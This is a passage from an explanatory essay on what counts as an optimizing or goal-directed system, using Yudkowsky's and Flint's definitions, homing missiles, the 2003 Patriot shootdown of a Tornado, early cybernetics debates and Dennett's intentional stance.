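### The baseline and the effort

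Yudkowsky's measure also depends on what would have happened anyway. The toy calculation treats every arrangement of the steel as equally likely, which is false, since steel does not float in the air. Suppose arrangements are ranked by how low the steel lies, a simple ranking that nobody needs to invent after the event. If 100 of the 1,000 positions are on the riverbed, then under the toy calculation the chance that all 100 members are there is one in 10^100, and the heap of rubble scores 332 bits. If the calculation instead allows for unsupported steel falling, the heap scores almost nothing.

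*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the simple count with a default probability distribution, which represents what people would expect without the action. A score of 2 bits then means that a result at least this good had a one in four chance by default. Altair illustrates the choice of default with space probes that land all over a foggy planet and then roll into clusters. The clusters are surprising only to someone who doesn't know that the surface has craters. He concedes that there is not always a clear and objective way to measure optimization.

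One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem. A taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert should count as more optimization. But putting numbers on the two defaults requires already knowing what makes a task hard, which the measure was supposed to help explain. This is a strong objection to exact figures but a weaker one to rough comparisons, because a working bridge is an unlikely arrangement of steel under any reasonable default.

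Others complained that the score ignores effort. In the comments on *Optimization*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if everything slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes are misleading. Tim Tyler added that if the number of attempts doesn't matter, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky responds by separating power from intelligence, which he suggests measuring as power divided by the resources used. This separation seems right for questions about harm. Mosquito populations became resistant to DDT extremely wastefully, through the deaths of most of the insects, but the spray still stopped working.

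### Bottle caps and livers

Under a simpler definition, which involves no counting, a thing optimizes an outcome if the outcome would be worse without it. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed two counterexamples to definitions of this kind, a bottle cap and his own liver. Alex Flint discusses both in *The ground of optimization* (2020).

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle. Suppose a litre of water is in a room of 50 cubic metres, and that without the cap each molecule would be equally likely to end up anywhere in the room. The cap confines each molecule to one fifty-thousandth of that space, which amounts to about 15.6 bits of improbability. A litre of water contains roughly 3 × 10^25 molecules, so the total is about 5 × 10^26 bits. By this measure the cap is an extremely powerful optimizer, though all it does is stay in place.

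Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions rules out the bottle cap as an optimizer, because "a rigid disc that blocks the neck of the bottle" explains everything it does. The liver is harder to rule out this way because it is very complicated. Yet it is absurd to say that a person's liver is optimizing their bank balance, even though the balance would be much lower if the liver stopped working and the person could no longer earn money.

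In both examples, the outcome depends on something that does not steer towards it. This becomes clear when the situation changes so that a different action is needed to produce the outcome. When a person loses a job, the liver does nothing to make up for the lost wages, but when blood sugar rises after a meal, the liver takes up sugar and stores it. So there is a good case that the liver helps to steer blood sugar, but none that it steers income. Likewise, a bridge's toll revenue depends on every hanger, but no hanger pulls harder when revenue falls. The same is true of parts that are essential to a disaster. The core at Three Mile Island would probably have survived if the relief valve had closed, but the valve was not steering towards a meltdown.

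Flint instead thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether the fuel pump is the part of a car that does the moving. A person trying to make money and the surrounding economy together form a system that tends towards a higher bank balance despite many obstacles. He argues that, in general, nobody can pick out the part of such a system that does the optimizing, and that it is better to ask only about the whole. He may be giving up too early, since disturbing one quantity at a time did reveal something about the liver. But this approach leads him to a definition that needs neither a preference ordering nor a separate optimizer.

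### Returning to a course

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and that continues to do so when disturbed. The system includes both the thing that steers and the thing it steers, so a building project includes the builders, their tools, their food and the half-finished house. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders will replace it the next day.

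His simplest example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. The program stores an estimate, x, and tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope of this quantity, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate. If x starts at 1.0, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is

1.0 − 0.001 × (−4) = 1.004

The estimates continue upwards towards 1.41421. Now suppose that somebody breaks in while the program is running and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, and the next estimate is

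3 − 0.001 × 84 = 2.916

The value after that is about 2.840. The program has no record of the interference, but it is moving back toward the right answer. From either 1.0 or 3, it takes roughly 400 steps to come within 0.001 of that answer. Most software doesn't recover like this. If somebody overwrites an important variable in a program serving a web page, the program will probably crash or deliver the wrong page.

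In this example, the program reliably finds the positive root only from starting values between 0 and about 15.8. Flint describes the basin of attraction as every number the computer can store, which is too broad. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 0, the slope is zero and the program stops immediately with the wrong answer. If they enter 20, the next step overshoots to −11.84 and the program settles on the negative root, −1.41421. If they enter 30, the next two estimates are about −78 and 1,802, and they keep growing until the program fails. These failures do not count against the definition, because Flint stresses that every basin has an edge and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

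He applies the definition to a range of other systems, with these results:

| System | What happens after a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling in a valley | It rolls to the bottom from its new position | Yes, but a weak one |
| Growing tree | It replaces lost branches and goes on growing to full size | Yes |
| Billiard balls in motion | They come to rest in a different arrangement | No |
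| Satellite in orbit | It stays in its new orbit | No |
| Bottle of water with a cap | A molecule moved outside stays outside | No |

The bottle fails Flint's definition for a second reason. If the starting states are those with all the water inside, then the target is no smaller than the basin, and the water only stays where it was. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, which remains a rock without having moved towards being one. So his definition avoids Filan's first counterexample without relying on what an observer finds easy to describe.

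The tree shows why he does not require a mind or even a distinct steering part. A tree recovers from losing leaves and branches, and many trees sprout again after somebody cuts through the trunk. No single copy of its DNA steers the tree, since nearly every cell has a copy and changing one would hardly affect the tree. The DNA also does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that supply those cells. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors but does not make this particular tree grow.

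Some of the other verdicts depend on how one describes the target. The billiard balls do not return to any particular arrangement, but they always come to rest, however often somebody nudges them. If that is the target, the table passes. Flint is also not quite consistent about the satellite. Later in the essay he uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. The steady twisting of a bridge deck in the wind is a better example, because he had already written that an ideal satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

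### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint suggests three ways to compare optimizing systems. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance, and how severe, a system can undergo and still reach its target. The square-root program is robust to changes in one variable and to almost nothing else. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if somebody moves it to another street, but probably not if they alter the memory that holds its code.

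Duality is the degree to which one can separate the part of a system that steers from the part it steers. It is high for a robot that moves a vase around a room and low for a tree. If people push the vase, the robot will adjust, but cutting one wire in the robot may stop the whole process. High duality suggests that the steering part is a natural place to intervene, although not every dualistic system is so fragile. A program that runs on many computers might survive the loss of several.

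Retargetability is how easily a tiny physical change can give a system a different target without making it worse at reaching one. Changing a 2 to a 3 in the square-root program makes it find the square root of three, and a few changes to a robot's memory could make it move the vase to a different corner. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The tree is in between, since its leaves would grow in a different shape if somebody edited the genes in all its cells at once.

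Retargetability can make a system safer or more dangerous. It allows people to correct a system that has the wrong target, but it also means that a small mistake or a malicious edit can turn a capable system towards something else without making it any less capable. A bridge has no target to change, so damage only makes it worse at carrying loads.

### Does a falling bridge have a target?

An overloaded bridge seems to satisfy Flint's definition, much like the ball in the valley. The steel ends up on the riverbed whichever lorry triggers the collapse, whether it happens in summer or winter, and whether the north or south end gives way first. If a passing barge knocks a falling girder sideways, the girder still lands on the riverbed.

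Flint's treatment of the whole universe offers one way to exclude the rubble. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe is moving towards maximum entropy. Entropy can be understood as a measure of how many detailed arrangements fit a general description, so a thin, even gas has high entropy and a galaxy full of stars has low entropy. Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. Nearly all its possible arrangements are already at or close to maximum entropy, so a target of maximum entropy is almost as large as the basin.

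For the toy bridge, this argument gives two different answers, depending on how the target is described. If the target is "an arrangement that will not carry a lorry", it includes all but a million of the 10^300 arrangements, which is practically the whole basin, so the collapse does not count as optimization. If the target is "all the steel on the riverbed", it includes 100^100, or 10^200, arrangements, which is only one part in 10^100 of the basin, so the collapse does count. Both descriptions are natural, and the bridge falls in the same way under either.

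Flint insists on analysing complete physical systems, but if that means counting every atom, then the ball in the valley, the tree and the building site are no more optimizing systems than the rubble is. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) explains that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never turn into the same state. A closed system therefore cannot go from many possible detailed states to few. When the steel comes to rest, the energy of its fall heats the water and the mud, and the motion of their molecules preserves all the differences between one collapse and another.

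Daniel C concludes that optimization can reduce the entropy of only part of a system, and the rest has to make up for it. The steering part can release waste heat, store a record of what it has changed in its own memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is changing. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that forcing a switch into the "on" position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, and that people who care about the switch do not care about the photon. So somebody has to decide which features of the world matter before asking whether anything is optimizing them. Flint's two refinements for dealing with entropy, an outside source of power and a time limit, help with the fact that every machine eventually runs down, but somebody still has to choose which features matter.

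### A chemical spreading through a lake

A chemical that leaks into a lake spreads out from wherever it entered, and it keeps spreading if someone stirs the water. The entropy argument works much better here. With only 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the eastern or western half of the lake, there are about 10^30 possible arrangements, and only one has every molecule in the western half. In 99.997 per cent of the arrangements, each half contains between 30 and 70 molecules. A target that includes nearly every arrangement is worth almost zero bits of optimization, and with a realistic number of molecules, the share of arrangements that are roughly balanced is even closer to 100 per cent.

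Even so, the chemical passes if we record its concentration in ten zones of the lake instead of tracking molecules. Equal concentrations are then a single pattern among a huge number of possible patterns, and the lake always moves towards it. An attractor is, roughly, a set of states that a system moves into and does not leave. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* applies this idea to thermodynamics in general, treating the state of maximum entropy as an attractor because all the other states converge on it. But there is good reason to prefer the count of molecules. Each molecule wanders at random, with no tendency towards the empty parts of the lake, and the even pattern comes about only because it covers far more arrangements than any other.

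In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning one that a system can maintain only while energy or material keeps flowing through it. A living animal meets this condition because it has to keep eating. The condition would exclude the steel rubble, which stays on the riverbed without any such flow. It would also exclude the diluted chemical and the ball at the bottom of the valley, and many people would welcome the ball's exclusion.

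However, other things also meet this condition. The steady twisting of a bridge deck lasts only while the wind supplies energy, so it is a far-from-equilibrium attractor too. So is the concentration of DDT in a gull that keeps feeding in a contaminated marsh, where the bird eventually loses DDT as fast as it takes it in. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) raises the same objection to biological theories that equate agency with returning to a stable state. According to the paper, a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the standards that govern it have different origins. A cell maintains the conditions for its own existence, while an engineer chose the thermostat's temperature. This distinction is useful in biology but less useful for sorting hazards, because a machine could be just as hard to stop if somebody else had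 set its target.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) applies Heylighen's idea to four moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation whose patterns can look like swimming microbes. Each pattern keeps its form when something disturbs it, so persisting may in some sense be its goal. The study leaves open whether a basin's shape alone can provide a general measure of goal-directedness.

### Letting the weak cases in

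Several researchers accept the odd cases. Dovetail counts attractors as optimization but calls them "boring", on the grounds that the more interesting optimizers are agents. When a reader suspected that a solar flare would qualify under Altair's framework, Altair agreed that it probably would, as a ball rolling into a basin does. He expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, but he wants to understand the wider category first. Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree, with weak systems withstanding fewer kinds of disturbance than strong ones.

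On this view a collapsing bridge is an optimizing system, but such a weak one that the label hardly matters. The steel would keep falling after a knock from a barge, but a prop would stop it, and no small change would make it fall toward a different chosen target. The standing bridge deserves the label at least as much, because its stiffness and friction return it to its resting shape after a gust bends the deck slightly. That shape is the target, and the bridge can recover it from a small basin of nearby states. An overload pushes the bridge out of this basin, and in Flint's terms the collapse is the death of an optimizing system.

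This is a reasonable solution, but if nearly everything counts to some degree, we learn very little about a machine by finding out that it is an optimizing system. It is more useful to know details such as which disturbances the machine can withstand, and whether they include the ones its operators would use to stop it.

### Attractors and one-step answers

A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* complained that the definition merely restates the idea of an attractor. Flint acknowledges that mathematicians would call his optimizing systems dynamical systems with one or more attractors. The reviewer considered even the part about disturbances redundant, because a system that moves to its target from anywhere in the basin will also do so after a disturbance that leaves it in the basin.

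This is correct for a single disturbance, but not for a series of them. If somebody resets the square-root program's estimate to 3 after every 100 steps, each new value is well inside the basin, yet the estimate never gets below about 1.5. When disturbances repeat, whether a system reaches its target depends on how fast it recovers as well as on where the edge of the basin is. Speed matters in the same way when people are trying to stop a system, since they will probably try more than once.

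The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the definition groups together dangers that need very different solutions. A pandemic, runaway global warming and a dangerous AI could all count as optimizing systems. The reviewer thought learning sets an agent apart, because it lets the agent steer towards its target without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. Flint's definition does not mention learning. Robustness partly captures it, since a system that can learn will cope with more disturbances, but does not explain how the system copes.

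The definition also works poorly for problem-solvers that answer in one step. Suppose the task is to find the value of x that makes x² − 6x + 10 as small as possible. A program like Flint's would approach the answer in small steps. Another program could work out that the slope is 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 3. This second program has no running estimate to disturb, and if someone changes the 3 to a 7, the answer stays at 7. By Flint's definition, the second program is not an optimizing system, although it found the same answer with less work. Yudkowsky's measure gives both programs the same score because it depends only on the result.

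The best reply on Flint's behalf is that the test can be applied to a larger system. A satnav that calculates a route once and then switches off will not help a driver who misses a turning. But if the driver switches it on again and asks for a new route, the driver and satnav together return to their course. So a planning program that fails the test alone may pass it when combined with people or other software that will run it again when something goes wrong. A single answer can also allow for disturbances in advance, for example if a route includes instructions for what to do when a bridge is closed.

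## Guided missiles: goal-seeking with a fixed set of means

A homing missile corrects its course many times a second without human input, using a rule that can be written on one line. It steers far better than a falling bridge or a spreading chemical, but it can perform only one task.

An unguided rocket cannot change course in flight, so a gust of wind or a small aiming error may make it miss. A guided missile has movable fins or small thrusters that turn it. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, explains that a homing missile also carries a seeker, a sensor that measures the direction to the target aircraft. Some seekers detect the aircraft's heat, and others detect radio waves, such as a radar beam sent from the ground and reflected off the aircraft. The measurements improve as the missile gets closer, which makes homing more accurate than any other form of guidance.

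Missile engineers call the aircraft the target, but in the wider sense used for optimization processes, the target is the outcome in which the missile and the aircraft meet.

### How the steering works

The simplest way for a missile to hit a moving aircraft is to keep pointing straight at it. Many older missiles did this, but it tends to end in a chase from behind. Proportional navigation, which has been in use for more than half a century, steers the missile towards where the aircraft will be.

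Sailors have long known the principle. If another ship gets closer while staying in the same compass direction, the two ships are going to collide. For a missile, the line of sight is the imaginary straight line from the missile to the aircraft. If this line gets shorter without turning, the missile will hit. If the line turns, the missile is going to pass in front of the aircraft or behind it. The missile therefore accelerates sideways, in the direction in which the line is turning, by the amount

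a = N × V × λ̇

Here N is a constant that the designers choose, V is the closing speed (how fast the distance is shrinking) and λ̇ is the turning rate of the line of sight. Suppose that N is 3, the closing speed is 600 metres per second and the line is turning at 0.02 radians per second, or a little over one degree. The sideways acceleration is then

3 × 600 × 0.02 = 36 m/s²

This is about 3.7 g, or 3.7 times the acceleration of a falling stone. Missiles generally cannot directly control their forward acceleration, so they can do little except turn.

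The choice of constant matters because a line of sight tends to turn faster as the distance shrinks, just as a distant signal box seen from a train drifts slowly across the window and then whips past. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) shows that the steering is stable only if N is greater than 2. Its equations give the following turning rates for a missile that starts ten seconds away from an aircraft flying straight, if the missile responds instantly and the closing speed stays the same.

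| Seconds left | Turning rate if N = 1 | Turning rate if N = 2 | Turning rate if N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

With a constant of 3, the missile makes its hardest turn early and is flying almost straight by the end. With a constant of 1, it corrects too little at first, and the acceleration it needs then grows without limit, so a real missile would miss.

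Suppose the pilot tries to escape by starting a steady 4 g turn when the missile is on a perfect collision course, ten seconds from impact. The line of sight starts to rotate, and the missile turns in response. With N still at 3, the missile must accelerate at 6 g after five seconds and at 12 g at impact, three times the acceleration of the aircraft. It needs no information about which way the pilot will go, because it responds to each change in the line of sight as it happens. A girder falling from a bridge towards a boat cannot adjust its path in this way, so it lands in the water if the boat moves.

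By the same calculation, a pilot can escape a missile limited to 20 g by turning at 8 g. The missile would need 24 g at the end, so it would fall short in the last couple of seconds. *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) reports that by the mid-1970s, future aircraft and missiles were expected to be so agile that proportional navigation might not work against them. Engineers had better mathematics by then and used it to design new guidance laws. Unlike a mosquito population exposed to DDT, a missile that keeps missing doesn't change unless someone redesigns it.

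### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known attempt to say what such machines have in common with animals is a short paper from the Second World War by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to that work.

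*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies a thing's behaviour only by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what the thing is made of. The paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then divides behaviour four times.

| Division | An example that qualifies | An example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Active: the thing supplies its own energy | A torpedo with a motor | A stone that someone throws |
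| Purposeful: directed at a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
| Controlled by feedback during the action | A machine that follows a moving light | A frog striking at a fly |
| Predictive | A cat running to where a mouse will be | An amoeba following a source |

The clock fails the second division because its movement, however orderly, is not towards any final condition. A gun also fails because, although people use guns for a purpose, they can also fire them at random, and nothing in the gun's own working is directed at a hit. But a torpedo that homes on a ship is "intrinsically purposeful" on this account.

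This scheme depends mainly on feedback. In positive feedback, the output adds to the input, as when the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows deck produced vortices that twisted it further. In negative feedback, the remaining distance from a goal controls the behaviour, and the correction reduces that distance. Rosenblueth and his co-authors wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This is hard to reconcile with their third division, which allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on theories of purpose in biology, suggests that they used "feedback" in two ways. The frog needs a signal from the fly to start its strike, but after that it gets no signals that could change the strike.

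Negative feedback can become positive. If a machine following a light turns too far, the light will be on its other side, and it will turn back. If each overshoot is larger than the last, the machine will swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The feedback has then become positive for swings at that frequency. A badly designed missile could shake itself off course this way, much as the bridge deck shook itself to pieces. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The comparison led them to propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

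Proportional navigation also complicates the fourth division. A missile that uses it heads for a future meeting point, as the cat does, but the basic law uses only the present closing speed and turning rate, with no forecast of where the aircraft will be. Anyone who watched the missile from outside, as the 1943 method requires, would call it predictive, though the prediction is in the geometry that its designers worked out.

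### Taylor's objections

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticized nearly every part of the scheme. One complaint was that the definition of behaviour is far too broad, because a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it, as a parked car does when a bus goes past. Taylor was right about the wording, but the objection barely weakens the scheme, because the parked car supplies no energy and the first division therefore excludes it.

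Taylor, a philosopher, also made a more serious complaint, about the word "correlation". The 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event, but it never defines "correlation". In ordinary English, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, a stone that rolls down a hill reaches a goal, because it comes to rest in a definite relationship to the ground, and so does the steel of a fallen bridge when it settles on the riverbed. Robin Hanson later raised a very similar difficulty about rankings invented after the event. The objection still holds against that definition. It has less force against negative feedback, because the distance left to the bottom of the hill does not control how the stone rolls.

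A third objection concerned a torpedo that a ship is hauling in by a cable fixed to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo will reach the ship, and it will follow when the ship turns or a wave knocks it sideways, but it seems absurd to say that it is seeking the ship. One could answer that the torpedo is passive because the ship supplies the energy, but Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up that answer in their reply. According to Nahas, they widened the scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. If a compass needle counts as purposeful because it swings back to north, it is hard to see why the torpedo on the cable should not.

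It is better to accept the roped torpedo as a weak case, like Alex Flint's ball in a valley, and explain how it differs from a homing torpedo. The cable both connects the roped torpedo to the ship and drags it there. A homing torpedo receives only a faint signal and uses its own motor and rudder to act on it, so a small change to its electronics could send it after something else. The similarity still matters to the ship's crew, because steering away will not save them from either torpedo, while cutting the cable or blocking the signal might.

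Taylor also doubted whether anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without implicitly relying on some person's purposes. People say that a torpedo's goal is to hit the ship because they know why somebody built it. Nahas similarly argues that a knife or a torpedo gets its purpose from a maker or user who already has purposes, so a theory that starts from machines cannot explain what purpose is in a living thing.

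In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly everything in their paper. Their strongest argument, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is that if a car is chasing a man, it makes no difference to an analysis of the car's behavior whether a driver or an automatic device is steering. They also challenged Taylor to give his own account of purpose, and he answered in terms of desires and beliefs, which rules out purpose in missiles because they have no beliefs.

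Part of this dispute is about the word "purpose". Taylor had the better argument about what it ordinarily means, but the man in the road has good reason to side with Rosenblueth and Wiener. One of Taylor's points also matters for safety, which is that a machine does not necessarily steer towards the outcome its makers wanted. The 1943 method looks only at behaviour, so it cannot show that a machine has reached the wrong goal. Later researchers have tried to identify a system's goal by testing what it would do in different circumstances, but this too reveals only what the system steers towards.

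### What a missile cannot do

A missile's designers decide in advance what its seeker can detect, how its guidance computer converts those measurements into commands, and how sharply the missile can turn. Often the missile does not select which aircraft to chase. According to Palumbo, a weapon control system first tracks an object and determines whether it is a threat that the missile can reach. The final homing phase may last tens of seconds or only a few. The missile steers very well within these limits but can do almost nothing outside them.

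A missile's limits are clearest when it fails. If an ordinary anti-aircraft missile flies past an aircraft without exploding, it cannot wait at the airfield, damage the fuel supply or persuade the pilot to land. Some torpedoes circle round and search again after a miss, but they follow a pattern that engineers programmed.

The missile also does not protect the things it depends on. In semi-active homing, a radar on a ship or on the ground lights up the aircraft with a beam, and the missile follows the reflection. If somebody switches off the beam, the missile loses its signal. It can do nothing to prevent this, because its guidance law contains no variable for the radar crew. The missile would also fly the same way if somebody blew up its launcher a second after it left.

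Fuel is a less clear case, because managing it looks a little like looking after a resource. Palumbo lists managing the missile's energy among the important jobs of its guidance system, so that enough speed remains for the last hard turns. The designers foresaw this need and wrote a rule for it, but the missile does not acquire or guard anything else useful. It is a narrow optimizer that steers in a single kind of situation with a fixed set of means, and a wider range of means would make it a different sort of hazard.

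### Following the heat

A heat-seeking missile follows heat because heat is easier to detect than an aircraft. The heat is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target. The difference between the two usually doesn't matter, because the aircraft is the only very hot object in that part of the sky.

A pilot can draw a heat-seeking missile away from the aircraft by dropping a burning decoy flare that gives off more infrared radiation than the engines. A simple seeker steers towards the average position of all the heat sources it detects, weighted by brightness. If the flare is four times as bright as the engines, the seeker aims four fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the aim point moves with it, until the aircraft leaves the seeker's view and the missile follows only the flare.

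Designers have improved seekers in response, for instance by making them compare heat at two wavelengths, because a flare and an engine have different temperatures. Other designers have then made flares that look more like engines. The designers do all this learning in laboratories and on test ranges. A missile in flight cannot detect that its target does not fly like an aircraft unless somebody has already given it a rule for telling the difference.

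When a missile follows a flare, its steering still works. Every part does what its designers intended, and the missile may hit the flare very accurately. A jammed fin, by contrast, does break the steering, because the missile may detect the heat and still be unable to turn towards it. Whether following the flare counts as a failure depends on whether the missile's target is a source of heat or an aircraft. For predicting where the missile will go, the target is a source of heat.

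### The Tornado over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The missile had steered well, but its operators and their equipment had misidentified the aircraft.

The official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for such a missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should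 have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Military aircraft also carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which replies automatically to a radio signal. The Patriot crew sent an encrypted signal and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit display did not show. All the coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and the crew had poor information about what else was in the sky.

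The missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognizing threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. They fired in self-defence and within their rules. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

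The mistake came about much as the accident at Three Mile Island did, through several modest faults that coincided. Two checks that might each have saved the aircraft failed on the same night. What followed was different, because the missile's steering corrected errors of position and would have closed in on the Tornado as effectively as on an Iraqi weapon. The steering could not correct the mistake, since feedback corrects only the errors it measures and the steering did not measure whether its target was friendly.

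A bridge cannot fail in this way. A council may build one in the wrong place, but that is the planners' mistake, and the bridge does not act on it. A bridge fails when it can no longer do its job, and stronger steel or a better-shaped deck would usually have helped. The Tornado's crew died because a missile was very good at reaching its target. A faster or more agile missile would have been no safer for them, and a jammed fin might have saved their lives.

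The Register (2004) reports that eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down another friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The British inquiry's published recommendations include testing how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and coordinating airspace more closely. The senior officer who reviewed them added that every aircraft should check its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit should show a warning for every kind of failure. None of these changes affects how a Patriot missile steers.

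## How to tell whether a system pursues a goal

The path of a heat-seeking missile is easier to predict if one treats the hottest thing in view as its goal, although its designers meant it to hit aircraft. This does not settle whether the missile itself has that goal or whether the goal is only a way of describing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett addressed this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and AI researchers have since built formal tests based on his idea or similar ones.

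### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who adopts the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who adopts the design stance assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance works only if the clock is functioning properly, so predicting the behaviour of a clock full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

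The third strategy is the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it desires. This works on people almost all the time, and on chess computers. Dennett also applies it to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

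If lightning qualifies, the category may seem too wide to be useful. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a condition he calls unity. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Its physiology is unlikely to reveal what these behaviors have in common, but the goal of getting food does. A thermostat has one switch and one measurement, so it has no variety of behavior to unify. A heat-seeking missile is much closer to the thermostat than to the animal in this respect.

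Dennett's answer to where goals are is a compromise. He holds that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but that people can detect it only by trying the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. Observers choose which description to use, but their preferences don't affect whether its predictions come true. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and its failure is as much a fact about them as the intentional stance's success. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, Dennett contrasts an Earthling, who predicts people's actions from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts every physical movement. The Earthling's predictions come true through such a complicated series of events that their success would look miraculous without the intentional stance.

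### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the choice between stances into a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input, and an agent description names a function that the system tries to maximize. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

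The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift a probability. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D the same average for the device descriptions. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in the next square and to its own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, it can face 24 situations, and there are about 280 trillion ways to assign a move to each. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Their figures imply the following odds.

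| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Very high |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is better evidence of an agent than the direct one to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple set of reactions would be unlikely to get there. The result for the random path is less sensible, because the calculation has to divide all the probability between two descriptions, neither of which fits the path well.

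Another path led towards one balloon and then turned away to a different one. The verdict on it depends on whether we assume that agents can change their goals. If they never can, the device description is favoured by about a trillion to one. If they occasionally can, the agent description is favoured by about 700 trillion to one. The verdict on the wall-following path also depends on an assumption, because the list of possible goals contained only balloons. Orseau and colleagues point out that "turn when there is a wall in front" is just as simple as saying that the triangle wants to avoid walls, though they admit that the second description is tempting.

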